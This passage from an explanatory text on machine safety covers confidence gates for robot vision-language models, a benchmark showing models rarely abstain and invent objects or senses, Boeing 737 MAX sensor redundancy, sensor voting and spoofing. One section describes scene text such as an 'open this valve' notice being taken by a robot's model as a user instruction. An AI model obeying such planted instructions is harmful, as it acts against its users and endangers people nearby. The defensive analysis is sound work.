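| Object | 68% | 0.542 | 0.793 | 69% |
| Goal | 76% | 0.641 | 0.811 | 81% |
| Long tasks | 54% | 0.468 | 0.838 | 74% |

On the long tasks, the plain average was slightly worse than chance, but the full method was much better. Weights learned only on the Spatial tasks also carried over fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.82 on the other three groups.

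The accuracy figures, which depend on the chosen threshold, are less impressive. On the Object tasks, accuracy fell from 74% with the plain average to 69% with the full method, about the same as predicting success every time. This may be partly because Tang and colleagues chose the threshold that maximises the share of failures caught minus the share of successes wrongly flagged. Since failures were about half as common as successes, this rule treats a missed failure as roughly twice as bad as a false alarm, regardless of how harmful each one actually is.

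The evidence on shaky movements is also mixed. The tuned method gave reversals of direction much more weight on the Spatial and long tasks, but much less on the Object and Goal tasks. Shaking may therefore be a warning sign only in some tasks. All the results come from one model in simulation. The method also scored complete runs, whereas a gate would need the warning before the robot drops the object, and an average over several seconds can be slow to rise.

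### Act, think or abstain

A gate can also assess the whole task before the robot moves. Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026), in *Act, Think or Abstain*, built one with three outcomes. It works as follows:

1. The VLA converts the first camera images and the instruction into embeddings. The software joins the two and compresses the result to 64 numbers.
2. A statistical model describes where earlier successful runs lie in this space, as three overlapping clusters. The new task's score is its distance from the nearest cluster, adjusted for the cluster's shape.
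3. A small neural network turns the score into probabilities for "act", "think" and "abstain", and the software picks the most probable. The researchers trained it on successful runs as examples of "act", failed runs as examples of "abstain", and artificial mixtures of the two as examples of "think".
4. If the result is "act", the robot starts. If it is "abstain", the robot doesn't attempt the task.
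5. If the result is "think", the VLA's vision-language part describes the scene and suggests intermediate goals. The software adds this text to the instruction and calculates the score again. The robot then starts only if the new result is "act". A second "think" counts as "abstain", so the robot can't keep deliberating.

Thinking gives the robot a fuller description but no new sensor reading, so a misleading camera image can make the description misleading too. Picking the most probable outcome also ignores the consequences of being wrong. In one published example, the network gave "act" 61% and "think" 39%, and the robot acted. A 61% probability may be enough for moving a bowl but not for handling something dangerous.

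The classifier's macro F1, which reflects both missed cases and wrong calls, averaged over the three outcomes, was 85.8% with SmolVLA and 87.5% with another VLA, π<sub>0</sub>. When Izzo and colleagues added separate image and text scores and another distance measure to the joint score, the classifier's F1 with SmolVLA fell to 71.4%. A network trained directly on the embeddings, without a distance score, recognised only 10.5% of the "think" cases.

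They then ran 1,440 simulated tasks, half with each VLA. Some were standard LIBERO tasks, and others had changed objects, positions, wording, goals or surroundings. The gate abstained 682 times, and in 641 of those cases (94%) the robot would have failed. It let the robot act 758 times, and the published success rates imply that about 50 of those runs failed. The extra descriptions also raised the number of successes from 637 to 708.

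The 94% partly reflects how easy some of the decisions were. In the tasks with changed positions or goals, SmolVLA without the gate succeeded in only 2 of 240 runs, so always abstaining would have been right in the other 238. Keller and colleagues also found, with their own score, that it is easier to recognise a kind of task that a model almost always fails than to predict which run of a feasible task will fail. On standard LIBERO tasks, where π<sub>0</sub> usually succeeds, the gate caught 80% of failures and wrongly stopped 12% of successes. It still did better than the two existing failure detectors in the comparison.

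The researchers also tested the gate on a real tabletop arm, with 30 runs of each kind:

| Tasks | Success without the gate | Success with the gate | Runs in which the robot acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90% | 97% | 30 |
| Familiar, with unknown objects nearby | 37% | 50% | 15 |
| Unknown objects or ambiguous instructions | 7% | 13% | 5 |

The robot acted in 50 runs and failed in only 2 of them. Of the 40 abstentions, 34 prevented a failure and 6 were unnecessary. The gate delayed the first movement by about half a second in simulation, or 1.6 seconds if the robot had to run a reasoning step. The gate decides once, before the robot starts, so it can't respond if someone moves the cup halfway through the task. To handle such changes, a robot would need a second gate that keeps checking during the movement, which the entropy score could do.

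### Better guesses with worse confidence

Many robots use a general vision-language model to interpret a scene, often through an online service that returns text but no probabilities. In that case, the robot's software can prompt the model to state its confidence, or repeat the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree.

A robot that shares a kitchen with a person may need to predict what the person will do next. In *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation*, Du, Bowman and colleagues (2026) showed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from Google, short first-person videos of people cooking and asked it to list the person's ten most likely next actions. They asked five times for each video and combined the lists in three ways: by counting votes, by weighting the votes by the model's stated confidence, and by comparing how the lists ranked each pair of actions.

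On the first of two video collections, the results were:

| Method | Right action among the ten | Top guess correct | Calibration error of top guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer only | 42.5% | 16.0% | 24 points |
| Votes | 40.1% | 16.2% | 60 points |
| Weighted votes | 40.3% | 16.2% | 62 points |
| Pairwise ranking | 48.7% | 15.1% | 70 points |

Pairwise ranking produced the best lists but the least reliable confidence estimates. Its top guess was right only 15% of the time, so underconfidence can account for at most 15 points of the 70-point calibration error, and the rest is overconfidence. Agreement between repeated answers is weak evidence that they are right, because the model often repeated the same wrong answer. Asking it five times and counting the votes made these errors look more certain.

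In one example, involving a person at a fridge, the method used changed which candidates passed a 39% threshold. Pairwise ranking left only "remove food", which was wrong. Weighted voting left only "close fridge", which was right. Simple voting left three candidates, including the right one, so a robot could have asked which was meant. The single answer left none.

Pairwise ranking can still be useful. Du and colleagues found that its accuracy stayed higher than the others' as they raised the threshold, although it then acted less often. An engineer could use such a score after recalibrating it, but could not treat the raw score as a probability. The study covers only one small model and simulated decisions. On the second collection, the top guess was right only about 3% of the time, too rarely for a robot to rely on.

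*VL-Calibration* (2026) argues that what a model expects from language can hide its uncertainty about the image, and it trains models to state separate confidence figures for seeing and reasoning. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested whether such figures depend on the steps the model writes down before answering. When parts of those steps were changed, the model's stated confidence in what it had seen barely moved in about 64–73% of cases, and in 70–79% after *VL-Calibration*'s training. The training may therefore bring confidence closer to average accuracy without tying it to what the model saw in a particular image.

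### Robots that rarely decline

The benchmark in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* pairs 1,250 images from five robot datasets with 6,069 instructions, in eight categories, on which a model should abstain. Some instructions refer to an object that isn't there, or could refer to any of several objects. Others are physically impossible, contradict themselves or need a sense the robot lacks, such as smell. The models described what they would do but did not move a robot.

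A vision-language model first listed the objects in each image. Fixed rules then found suitable problems, such as two similar cups, and inserted them into sentence templates. This makes the reason for declining easy to check, but if the first model missed an object, the test may count a sensible plan as an error. Another model classified each response as a plan or an abstention and agreed with human judgements in 97.5% of 200 trial cases.

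Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, in 39.0% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained in 26.4%, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model made for robots, in 16.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 12.9%. GPT-5.4 never abstained on the 420 instructions that could refer to several objects, and it abstained 10.4% of the time when the requested object was missing. More reasoning did not solve the problem for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, whose abstention rate fell from 14.2% without extra reasoning to 9.8% at the highest setting.

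To find out what GPT-5.4 did instead of abstaining, the researchers had another model sort its responses into groups. The six largest were:

| What GPT-5.4 did | Responses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a target arbitrarily | 964 | Moves the block on the right when the instruction fits several |
| Treated an uncertain object as identified | 702 | Names a particular object and plans to handle it |
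| Invented a target | 430 | Picks up a red card that doesn't exist |
| Assumed that a search would succeed | 287 | Scans the desk for a missing note, then picks it up |
| Invented a touch test | 188 | Squeezes an object to see if it is soft, without a touch sensor |
| Ignored a contradiction | 180 | Plans an ordinary placement although the instruction rules it out |

Some of these responses are worse than others. If someone asks for a wooden block and several are within reach, handing over the nearest may be less trouble than asking. Searching for a missing note is also reasonable if the robot stops when it doesn't find one. The test counts "I would first scan the area" as abstaining but a plan to search and then pick up the note as acting, so the score can depend on wording. Inventing an object, or a sense the robot lacks, is harder to defend because the rest of the plan depends on something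 false.

In the original prompt, the researchers also asked the models for a plan and never mentioned declining. When they described abstaining as valid robot behaviour and listed situations that call for it, the abstention rate on 1,000 of the benchmark's instructions rose from 18.2% to 90.8% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Much of the original failure therefore came from the prompt, since the models could recognise most of the problems when told to look for them. But the benchmark contains only instructions that call for abstaining, so a robot that refused everything would score 100%. To judge the new prompt, engineers would also need to know how many good instructions it makes the robot refuse.

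The companies have since released newer models, whose rates may well differ, but there seem to be no published results for them on this benchmark. The effect of the prompt suggests that a designer should test the complete robot, including its instructions, and not rely on a score for the model alone.

### Confident errors

A gate can stop a wrong action only if the robot's confidence score falls below the threshold. In the calibration table at the start of this section, the robot was wrong in 28 cases, and in 10 of them it stated 95% confidence. A threshold of 90% stops the other 18 errors but lets these 10 through. A threshold above 95% stops all 28, but it also stops every correct action. Recalibration would lower the stated 95% to 80%, since 40 of the 50 answers given at that confidence were right, but it wouldn't show which 10 were wrong.

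Each kind of uncertainty score misses different errors. Entropy is low when a model assigns a high probability to the wrong movement. Disagreement between models is low when they have all learned the same mistake from the same data. Distance from the training data is small when a dangerous situation looks ordinary. For example, a gas detector stuck at a normal value gives a reading that the robot has recorded thousands of times, so any check for unfamiliar data will pass it.

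The AUROC and the ECE don't directly show how often permitted actions turn out wrong. That share is more useful to a designer, and in the simulated tests by Izzo and colleagues it was about 50 in 758, or 7%. If 7% is too high given the harm each failure could do, and a stricter threshold would mostly block correct actions, the designer needs evidence from outside the model. For example, a second gas detector that works on a different principle could give a reading that conflicts with the frozen one. A confidence score calculated from the frozen reading can't provide that independent check.

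## Sensors that disagree, fail together or are deceived

The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors for its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. An aircraft stalls when this angle becomes too large. The automatic system that pushed the nose down before both fatal crashes relied on only one sensor, so it could not detect a wrong reading.

### How one reading kept pushing the nose down

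The system, MCAS, compensates for the aircraft's engines, which are larger than those of the previous 737 and sit higher and farther forward. At a high angle of attack, they make the control column feel lighter than US regulations allow. MCAS restores the feel by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, so that the nose tends to drop. Airliners rarely fly in conditions where this is needed, such as a tight turn at high speed or the approach to a stall.

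The FAA's review explains how a single fault could lead to a series of commands:

1. The sensor gives a falsely high angle and keeps giving it.
2. MCAS tilts the stabiliser by a fixed amount, wherever the stabiliser already is. At low speed this can be up to 2.5°, which takes about nine seconds.
3. A pilot corrects the tilt with an electric switch on the control wheel, then releases the switch.
4. The release resets MCAS. Five seconds later, because the reading is still high, MCAS tilts the stabiliser again.

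If the pilots didn't fully undo each command, the tilt built up until they could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone.

The Lion Air 737 MAX that crashed in October 2018 had a faulty replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. The 737 MAX has a unit that reads each sensor and labels its values as valid, but the label shows only that the electrical circuit works. A miscalibrated sensor, or one bent by a bird, gives what the FAA calls "valid erroneous" data.

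The pilots were supposed to be the backup, but the same fault affected them. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed in March 2019, the loss of one sensor during take-off set off a false stall warning. FlightGlobal reports that French investigators believe this warning put the crew under rapidly growing stress before MCAS activated.

On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew encountered the same fault, switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. The FAA concluded at the time that an average crew could work out the problem. One success was weak evidence for that, and the agency later required a design whose safety does not depend on how quickly the crew reacts.

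### What the redesign changed

The new software compares the two sensors and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by more than 5.5° for a set time. Boeing based the limit on the sensors' tolerances and on normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. A much smaller limit would disable MCAS when nothing was wrong, and a much larger one would let it act on bad readings.

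Comparing two sensors can't show which one is wrong. Switching MCAS off when they disagree is reasonable because the aircraft can fly safely without it, but this response wouldn't suit a function the aircraft needs all the time.

If the sensors roughly agree, the software takes the middle value of the two current readings and its own previous result. Suppose the previous result was 3°, one sensor still reads 3° and the other swings between 1° and 5°. The result stays at 3°.

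Boeing also limited what MCAS can do when its data are wrong. It can now move the stabiliser only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, by no more than 2.5° in total. A separate limit disables it before the stabiliser moves too far for the pilots to control the nose with the column. These limits may be the most useful part of the redesign for designers of other machines, because they work even if nobody has foreseen the fault.

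The limits on MCAS's commands matter most when only one sensor is left. If the aircraft detects an electrical fault in one sensor, MCAS continues with the other and has no second reading to compare it with. The FAA considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. If one did happen, MCAS could still give only one limited command.

The two flight control computers now also check each other's stabiliser commands. For this check, the standby computer switches to the same input data as the active one. The check can therefore catch a faulty chip but not a faulty sensor, because faulty sensor data would make both computers calculate the same wrong command.

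The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) gives the findings of experts who had no part in the original certification. They judged the redesign safe, provided that Boeing and the FAA completed a list of further tasks. One task was to deal with a possible computer failure found during simulator tests.

### Voting

With three or more sensors, a machine can let the majority decide. Suppose the valve robot has three gas detectors, each of which gives a false alarm on 1% of leak-free readings and misses 1% of leaks. If their errors are independent, the results depend on how many alarms the gate requires:

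| Rule for closing the valve | False triggers | Missed triggers |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 1% | 1% |
| At least one of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| At least two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two detectors, a designer can make either missed leaks or false alarms very rare, but roughly doubles the other error. Closing the valve when either detector sounds an alarm suits a dangerous gas, while requiring both alarms suits a plant where stoppages do more harm than leaks. The redesigned MCAS follows a rule much like the second, acting only when its sensors roughly agree.

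A third detector makes both errors rare. For an individual error rate *q*, the two-out-of-three rule fails if exactly two detectors are wrong or all three are:

3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³

At *q* = 1% this is 0.0298%, about 34 times better than one detector.

But a vote discards useful information. If 1 reading in 1,000 is taken during a leak, an alarm that requires at least two of three detectors is correct about 77% of the time. That figure combines two different cases. If all three detectors signal a leak, the probability of a leak is 99.9%. If only two do, it is 9%, the same as after an alarm from a single detector, because the third detector's silence cancels out one of the alarms.

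The costs of the minor leak put the threshold for closing the valve without asking at 80%, so the robot should close it after three alarms and ask an operator after two. A gate that receives only the result of the vote can't distinguish two alarms from three.

### When the errors are shared

The detectors may have come from the same factory, and the same technician may have calibrated them on the same day. One mistake could then affect all three. Engineers call this a **common-cause failure**. A simple way to model it is to assume that a fraction *β* of each detector's faults affects all three at once.

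Suppose *β* is 5%. Each detector still gives a false alarm 1% of the time, but 0.05 percentage points of this now come from faults that set off all three. The shared faults alone cause more false triggers than the 0.03% calculated for three independent detectors:

| Rule for closing the valve | False triggers, independent faults | False triggers, 5% shared |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of two | 1.99% | 1.94% |
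| Both of two | 0.01% | 0.059% |
| At least two of three | 0.03% | 0.077% |

The two-out-of-three rule is now only 13 times better than a single detector. Adding more detectors of the same kind can't bring the rate below 0.05%, because they would all give the same false alarm.

Shared faults weaken the evidence from a unanimous vote even more. They lower the probability of a real leak from 99.9% to 66% when all three detectors signal one. At 66%, the robot should ask an operator about the minor leak instead of closing the valve. A designer who assumed that the detectors fail independently would have the robot close the valve, even though about one in three of these alarms would be false.

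The 5% is only an assumption, and the true figure is hard to measure because shared faults are rare. But even a small share matters, and shared faults account for more of the remaining risk as individual detectors improve. If each detector is wrong 1% of the time, shared faults become the main cause of false triggers in a two-out-of-three vote once they exceed about 3% of all faults. If each is wrong only 0.1% of the time, that threshold drops to about 0.3%.

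Designers can reduce the share by using detectors that work on different principles. Some gas detectors burn a little of the gas on a heated element, and others measure how much infrared light the gas absorbs. Certain chemicals disable the heated element but leave the infrared detector working, while a dirty lens does the opposite. Having different people service the detectors on different days also helps, because one person's mistake is then less likely to affect them all.

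### Two frozen sensors against one that worked

XL Airways Germany flight 888T crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, on 27 November 2008, killing all seven people on board. The Airbus A320 had three angle-of-attack sensors. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the sensors. Water entered two of them and froze during the cruise, blocking both at almost the same angle. David and Sartorius, who took part in the investigation for the BEA, France's air accident bureau, describe it in *Hands across the sea* (2011).

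According to findings from the bureau's report, reproduced in Albright's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA*, the two sensors stuck within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2° and 3.8°. Both values were normal for cruise, and the aircraft's monitoring gave no warning.

The crew were checking the aircraft before its return to its owner, Air New Zealand. One check was to slow down until the automatic stall protection activated. Airbus's manual for such flights places this check at about 14,000 feet, but the crew improvised it at about 3,000 feet. The protection could not work because two sensors were frozen. The cockpit display also showed the wrong activation speeds, which fell as the aircraft slowed, so the crew kept waiting.

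The third sensor still worked, and the stall warning sounded close to the correct angle. By then the stabiliser had moved fully nose-up. When the captain applied full power, the nose rose too far and he lost control. The frozen sensors were therefore one of several causes, along with the low altitude, the crew's lack of training for such flights and the stabiliser's position.

A later incident shows more directly how a system that compares sensors can reject the correct one. On 5 November 2014, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board was climbing out of Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze at about 4.5°. Germany's air accident bureau, the BFU (2015), describes the incident in an interim report.

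The A321's stall protection activates at a lower angle as the aircraft flies faster. During the climb, that angle fell to 4.2°, below the frozen reading. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the protection pushed the nose down although the aircraft was not close to a stall. The aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute until the commander pulled his control stick all the way back.

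About a minute after the dive began, the flight control computers rejected the third sensor. They compare each reading with the average of all three and reject one that is too far away. If two frozen sensors read *a* and the working one reads *t*, the average is (2*a* + *t*)/3. The distances from it are:

frozen sensors: |*a* − *t*| / 3    working sensor: 2|*a* − *t*| / 3

The working sensor is always twice as far from the average as each frozen one, so it is the first to cross any limit on that distance. Taking the middle reading instead of the average wouldn't help, because the middle reading comes from a frozen sensor.

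The rejection did not cause the dive, since the computers used only the first two sensors for this calculation while both were available. But the rejection made the fault harder to find. A failure message pointed to the third sensor, and technicians on the ground suggested switching off its data unit if necessary. The crew did so, found that nothing changed and switched it back on.

The technicians on the ground then looked at the individual readings from all three sensors, which let them see what the vote had missed: the first two sensors might be frozen. The crew switched off the second unit about 55 minutes after the dive began. The flight controls then changed to a mode without the faulty protection, and the autopilot worked again.

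Even when computers correctly reject bad data, the machine needs a safe way to continue. Lacagnina's *Sustained Stall* describes an airliner whose blocked pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed, produced unreliable readings. The flight control system rejected the data as designed, disengaged the autopilot and switched to a mode with fewer protections, which left the pilots with a difficult task and almost no warning. The startled pilot accidentally raised the nose steeply, and the aircraft stalled.

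### Checking readings against physics

Unlike a vote, which compares sensors with one another, a plausibility check compares a reading with other information the machine has about the world, so it can reveal a fault even when all the sensors agree.

Flight 888T had such a check. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from its angle of attack, while another subtracted the fuel used from the take-off weight. The two results diverged, and a message to check the weight appeared. According to Albright, the crew didn't notice it.

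The physics behind the check is simple. In steady, level flight, lift equals weight. Lift depends on the angle of attack and increases with the square of the airspeed. If an aircraft slows by 20%, it has to raise its angle of attack to stay level. If the angle reading is frozen, the calculated weight instead falls by 36%, since 0.8² = 0.64. An airliner can't lose a third of its weight in a minute, so at least one input must be wrong. (A real calculation also has to allow for the flaps and the density of the air.)

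The valve robot could compare the flow of gas into and out of the pipe, since less should leave than enters if gas is escaping. But flowmeters have errors too. If each meter can be off by 1% and 1,000 kg of gas pass through every hour, their readings could differ by about 20 kg an hour without any leak. The meters couldn't confirm a leak of 5 kg an hour, so a normal flow reading shouldn't cancel the alarm.

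The general form of the check uses the difference between the measured and the predicted value, which engineers call the residual:

flag the reading if |measured − predicted| > *kσ*

where *σ* is the usual size of the residual and *k* sets how strict the check is. If the errors follow a bell curve, *k* = 3 flags about 0.27% of good readings. That seems rare, but at ten independent readings a second it means a false flag every 37 seconds. Designers often require the difference to last for some time, as Boeing did. The 737 MAX warns its pilots about disagreeing sensors only after a difference of more than 10° has lasted more than ten seconds. The delay prevents false warnings but also gives a real fault more time to cause harm.

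A plausibility check can miss a sensor that drifts slowly, because its readings may never make an impossible jump. It can also miss a fault when the prediction comes from the faulty sensor itself, as when a robot uses its last position reading to predict the next one. The weight check on flight 888T worked because fuel consumption did not depend on the angle-of-attack sensors.

### Checking that a reading is fresh

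A machine can reject old data by recording when each reading was taken and setting a maximum age. The limit depends on how fast the situation changes. If a car travels at 30 metres per second and its braking decision can tolerate an error of 1.5 metres, a distance reading is usable for 0.05 seconds. If a robot moves at 1 metre per second and can tolerate an error of half a metre, the reading is usable for 0.5 seconds.

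A recent timestamp doesn't guarantee a recent measurement. The frozen sensors on the A321 kept sending new messages, but the recorded angle stayed the same for about an hour and a half.

Real measurements usually fluctuate, so one way to catch this is to look for readings that vary too little. The BFU received several analyses in which airlines had searched past flights for angle-of-attack sensors stuck at a constant value. The airlines used different methods, and the BFU had not yet worked out how often such an incident might happen.

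This check needs care, because some working sensors give readings that barely change. A gas detector in clean air may show zero for months. To test the detector, the robot could release a small puff of test gas and see whether the reading rises.

### Giving reliable sensors more weight

Voting gives each sensor equal influence, but some are more accurate than others. If two sensors measure the same distance and their errors are independent, the best simple estimate weights each reading by 1/*σ*², where *σ* is the sensor's typical error:

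estimate = (*x*<sub>1</sub>/*σ*<sub>1</sub>² + *x*<sub>2</sub>/*σ*<sub>2</sub>²) / (1/*σ*<sub>1</sub>² + 1/*σ*<sub>2</sub>²)

Suppose a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, puts an obstacle at 20 metres with a typical error of 0.1 metres, and a camera puts it at 21 metres with a typical error of 0.5 metres. The lidar reading gets 25 times the weight of the camera reading, so the combined estimate is 20.04 metres, with a typical error of just under 0.1 metres.

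Now suppose the camera's estimate is 24 metres. The formula gives 20.15 metres and the same typical error as before, because the error depends only on the two values of *σ*. The sensors differ by almost eight times what their errors would explain, yet the result looks just as reliable. A machine should therefore check whether its sensors are consistent before it combines them. If they aren't, one may be faulty, or they may be measuring two different objects.

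Shared errors cause a similar problem. Averaging two equally accurate sensors with independent errors reduces the typical error by 29%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the reduction is only 5%. A machine that assumes the errors are independent will be overconfident, so a gate with a fixed threshold will let it act too often.

The weights also have to change with the conditions. A camera that is accurate at noon can be poor at night, and fog scatters a lidar's light. With fixed weights, a sensor has as much influence when it fails as when it works well.

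### When somebody deceives the sensors

Unlike a fault, an attack can be timed, so someone could make a driverless car brake just when a lorry is close behind. The assumption that sensors fail independently is also wrong in an attack, because a false signal that fools one sensor will often fool every other sensor of the same type. Three identical satellite receivers in one car offer little more protection against such a signal than one.

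**Satellite positioning.** A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. The signals travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so small timing errors can shift the position a long way. The signals are also very weak when they reach the ground. An attacker can drown them out (jamming) or transmit false ones (spoofing). Jamming is usually easier to notice because the receiver loses its position, whereas a spoofed receiver still reports one.

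One defence is for the satellites to authenticate their signals. Europe's Galileo system, for example, adds data that let a receiver check that the navigation message is genuine. This stops an attacker from inventing a message, but it doesn't by itself stop someone from recording a genuine signal and sending it on late, because the message is still authentic.

A car can also compare its satellite position with a position calculated from the distance and direction its wheels and motion sensors have measured. The error in the calculated position grows over time. If an accelerometer is off by 0.01 metres per second squared, the calculated position is wrong by 0.5 metres after 10 seconds and by 18 metres after a minute. The comparison can catch a sudden jump in the satellite position, but a slow shift can stay within the expected error. Many vehicles also use satellite positions to correct their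 motion sensors, so a false position can gradually distort the estimate it is checked against.

**Lidar.** A lidar sends out pulses of light and calculates distance from the time they take to return. An attacker can send false light to make it detect an obstacle that isn't there or miss one that is. One defence, called physical challenge and response, is to vary the pulses unpredictably and accept only returns that match. If an attacker has a 50% chance of matching each challenge by luck, the chance of matching ten in a row is about 1 in 1,000.

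The stricter test also rejects more genuine returns. If the lidar misjudges 0.1% of genuine responses and requires ten correct ones, it will reject about 1% of real objects. The method also can't stop an attacker whose equipment detects each pulse and responds fast enough. A physical decoy passes every challenge because it reflects the light. Ordinary cameras can't use this defence in the same way because they send out no signal.

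An attacker can use a printed picture, a projected image or a pattern on an object to make a neural network misidentify objects in a camera's images, without touching the camera. Authenticating the camera's data doesn't prevent this, because the camera has recorded the scene correctly.

**Text in the scene.** Vision-language models read text in images, so written words can also mislead robots that use these models. The model may accept a false "valve shut" notice as fact, or treat a notice reading "open this valve" as an instruction from its user.

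The instruction is easier to guard against. A designer can restrict commands to authenticated channels and have separate software block any action outside the user's task. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the scene may also help, but that relies on the model the text is meant to mislead. But a robot can't ignore all text, because it needs labels to find the right valve and warning signs to avoid hazards. A false but believable label could also fool a person.

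The robot should therefore treat a notice as an unverified claim. If the notice says the valve is shut, the robot can check whether gas is still flowing. This works only if another sensor can test what the notice says. A lidar can confirm that the notice is on the wall but not that it is true.

The defences leave different gaps:

| Defence | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signal authentication | Invented satellite messages | Genuine signals sent on late |
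| Challenge and response | False light that doesn't match the lidar's pulses | A fast enough attacker, or a physical decoy |
| Comparison with motion sensors | Sudden jumps in position | A slow shift within the expected error |
| Comparison between sensor types | An attack that affects only one type | A decoy that looks real to both, or a claim only one can read |
| Limiting commands to trusted channels | Instructions written in the scene | False facts written in the scene |

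A high detection rate in tests is hard to interpret without knowing which attacks the researchers tried. An attacker who knows about a defence will avoid the attacks it catches. If attacks are rare, most flags will be false, as with the gas alarms. At one attack in a million trips, a check that wrongly flags 1 trip in 1,000 would give about a thousand false flags for every real one. An emergency stop after every flag would cause far more disruption than the attacks, so it might be better to slow down and rely on other sensors. But the attack rate isn't fixed, because people are more likely to try an attack that works.

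An attacker may also want the machine to do nothing. If the valve robot closes the valve only when two different detectors agree, an attacker must deceive both to cause a needless closure but only one to prevent a necessary one. If the robot acts on either alarm, the reverse is true. Comparing sensors therefore can't protect equally well against both kinds of attack. An attacker who creates enough disagreements could also overload the operators who have to resolve them.

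The designer has to decide which deception would do more harm. For an explosive gas, an attacker who can hide a leak is more dangerous than one who can stop the plant, so it is probably better to close the valve on either alarm. A detector alarm should then never be able to reopen the valve, so that a false alarm can stop production without releasing gas.

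## Waiting for more evidence and taking a second look

When a gate blocks an action because the evidence is too weak, the machine can often get better evidence by waiting a moment or looking again. This makes sense only if the next reading can add new information and the delay would do less harm than a wrong decision.

### What another reading adds

The effect of a new reading is easiest to calculate with odds:

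new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the reading is with a leak than without one. For an alarm from the valve robot's detector, it is 99% divided by 1%, or 99. After one alarm, the odds of a leak are about 1 to 10. A second, independent alarm multiplies them by 99, to about 10 to 1, which is the rise from 9% to 91% in the earlier example.

A stuck detector repeats its alarm whether or not gas is escaping. Each repeat has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability of a leak stays at 9% however many times the alarm sounds.

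In many real cases, the second reading is only partly independent of the first. Suppose solvent fumes cause most false alarms, and fumes that set off the detector once have a 50% chance of doing so again. The second alarm then has a likelihood ratio of about 2 and raises the probability of a leak to only 16%. A robot with no operator to ask should still leave the valve open, because its threshold for closing it is 17% for the minor leak.

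Waiting helps only if the source of the error has time to change. A gust passes in seconds, but fumes from an open drum can last all afternoon. Ten readings taken within one second in the same cloud of fumes provide little more evidence than one.

### When to stop taking readings

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a rule for deciding after each reading whether to stop or take another. His sequential probability ratio test needs two tolerated error rates: *a*, the share of leak-free cases in which the robot may wrongly conclude that there is a leak, and *b*, the share of leaks it may miss. (Here *b* is not the base rate.) The test works as follows:

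1. Start with the number 1.
2. After each reading, multiply it by that reading's likelihood ratio.
3. If the product reaches (1 − *b*)/*a*, conclude that there is a leak.
4. If it falls to *b*/(1 − *a*), conclude that there is no leak.
5. Otherwise, take another reading.

When the product reaches the upper limit, *K*, the readings are at least *K* times as probable with a leak as without one. The robot therefore reaches this limit at least *K* times as often when there is a leak as when there is none. It does so in about 1 − *b* of leaks, and so in at most about (1 − *b*)/*K* of leak-free cases. Setting *K* to (1 − *b*)/*a* keeps that share at or below about *a*.

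Suppose both tolerated error rates are 1% and a simpler detector is right 90% of the time. The limits are then 99 and 1/99. Each alarm multiplies the product by 9, and each quiet reading divides it by 9. Two alarms give 81, just short of the upper limit, and three give 729. The robot can therefore decide after three readings if they all agree. If they don't, it continues until one kind of reading outnumbers the other by three.

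If the errors are independent, this takes 3.7 readings on average, and the robot is wrong in 0.14% of cases. A robot that always took the same number of readings and went with the majority would need nine to be as accurate. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer readings on average.

The average number of readings needed depends heavily on their quality. A detector that is right only 60% of the time needs a lead of twelve, which takes an average of about 59 readings. Moving a sensor to a better position may save more time than taking readings faster.

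Wald's error rates also leave out the base rate. If only 1 case in 1,000 is a leak, three alarms from the 90% detector raise the probability to only 42%, even though the test has reached its upper limit. Closing the valve for the minor leak without asking required a probability of 80%, so the robot needs a lead of four alarms, which gives 87%. A designer can include the base rate by starting the calculation at the prior odds, and can base the stopping thresholds on the costs.

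The test has no time limit either. With the 90% detector and a required lead of three, about 7% of cases are still undecided after five readings and 2% after seven. A machine that can't wait indefinitely needs a deadline and a rule for what to do if the case is still undecided by then.

### Persistence filters

A persistence filter is a cruder version of the same idea. The machine acts only if a signal lasts for a set time or number of readings. Engineers can add one without knowing any likelihood ratios, which probably explains much of its appeal.

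Suppose the 90% detector takes one reading a second and the robot closes the valve after three alarms in a row. In clean air, any given three readings have a 0.1% chance of all being false alarms. But each second completes a new run of three readings, so the robot closes the valve needlessly about every 18 minutes on average. Requiring five alarms in a row extends this to about 31 hours, while the average delay in a real leak rises only from about 4 seconds to 7. These figures also assume independent errors, and a cloud of fumes that lingers for a minute would cause enough false alarms in a row to close the valve under either rule.

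A strict filter also discards evidence. A single quiet reading resets its count to zero, even after four alarms, whereas in Wald's test the same reading would cancel only one alarm. A common compromise is to require a certain number of alarms among the most recent readings.

Implanted defibrillators wait for more evidence by counting fast heartbeats, and one slow beat does not reset the count. *State of the art of ICD programming*, a review of their settings, describes devices that required 12 fast beats out of 16, and later ones that required 18 out of 24 or 30 out of 40. At 200 beats a minute, 12 beats take 3.6 seconds and 30 take 9 seconds.

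### Looking in a different way

A machine can often get more information by changing how it takes a reading than by repeating the same one. Roboticists call this active sensing. A robot can move its camera to see behind an obstacle, press an object to find out whether it is soft, or switch to another instrument.

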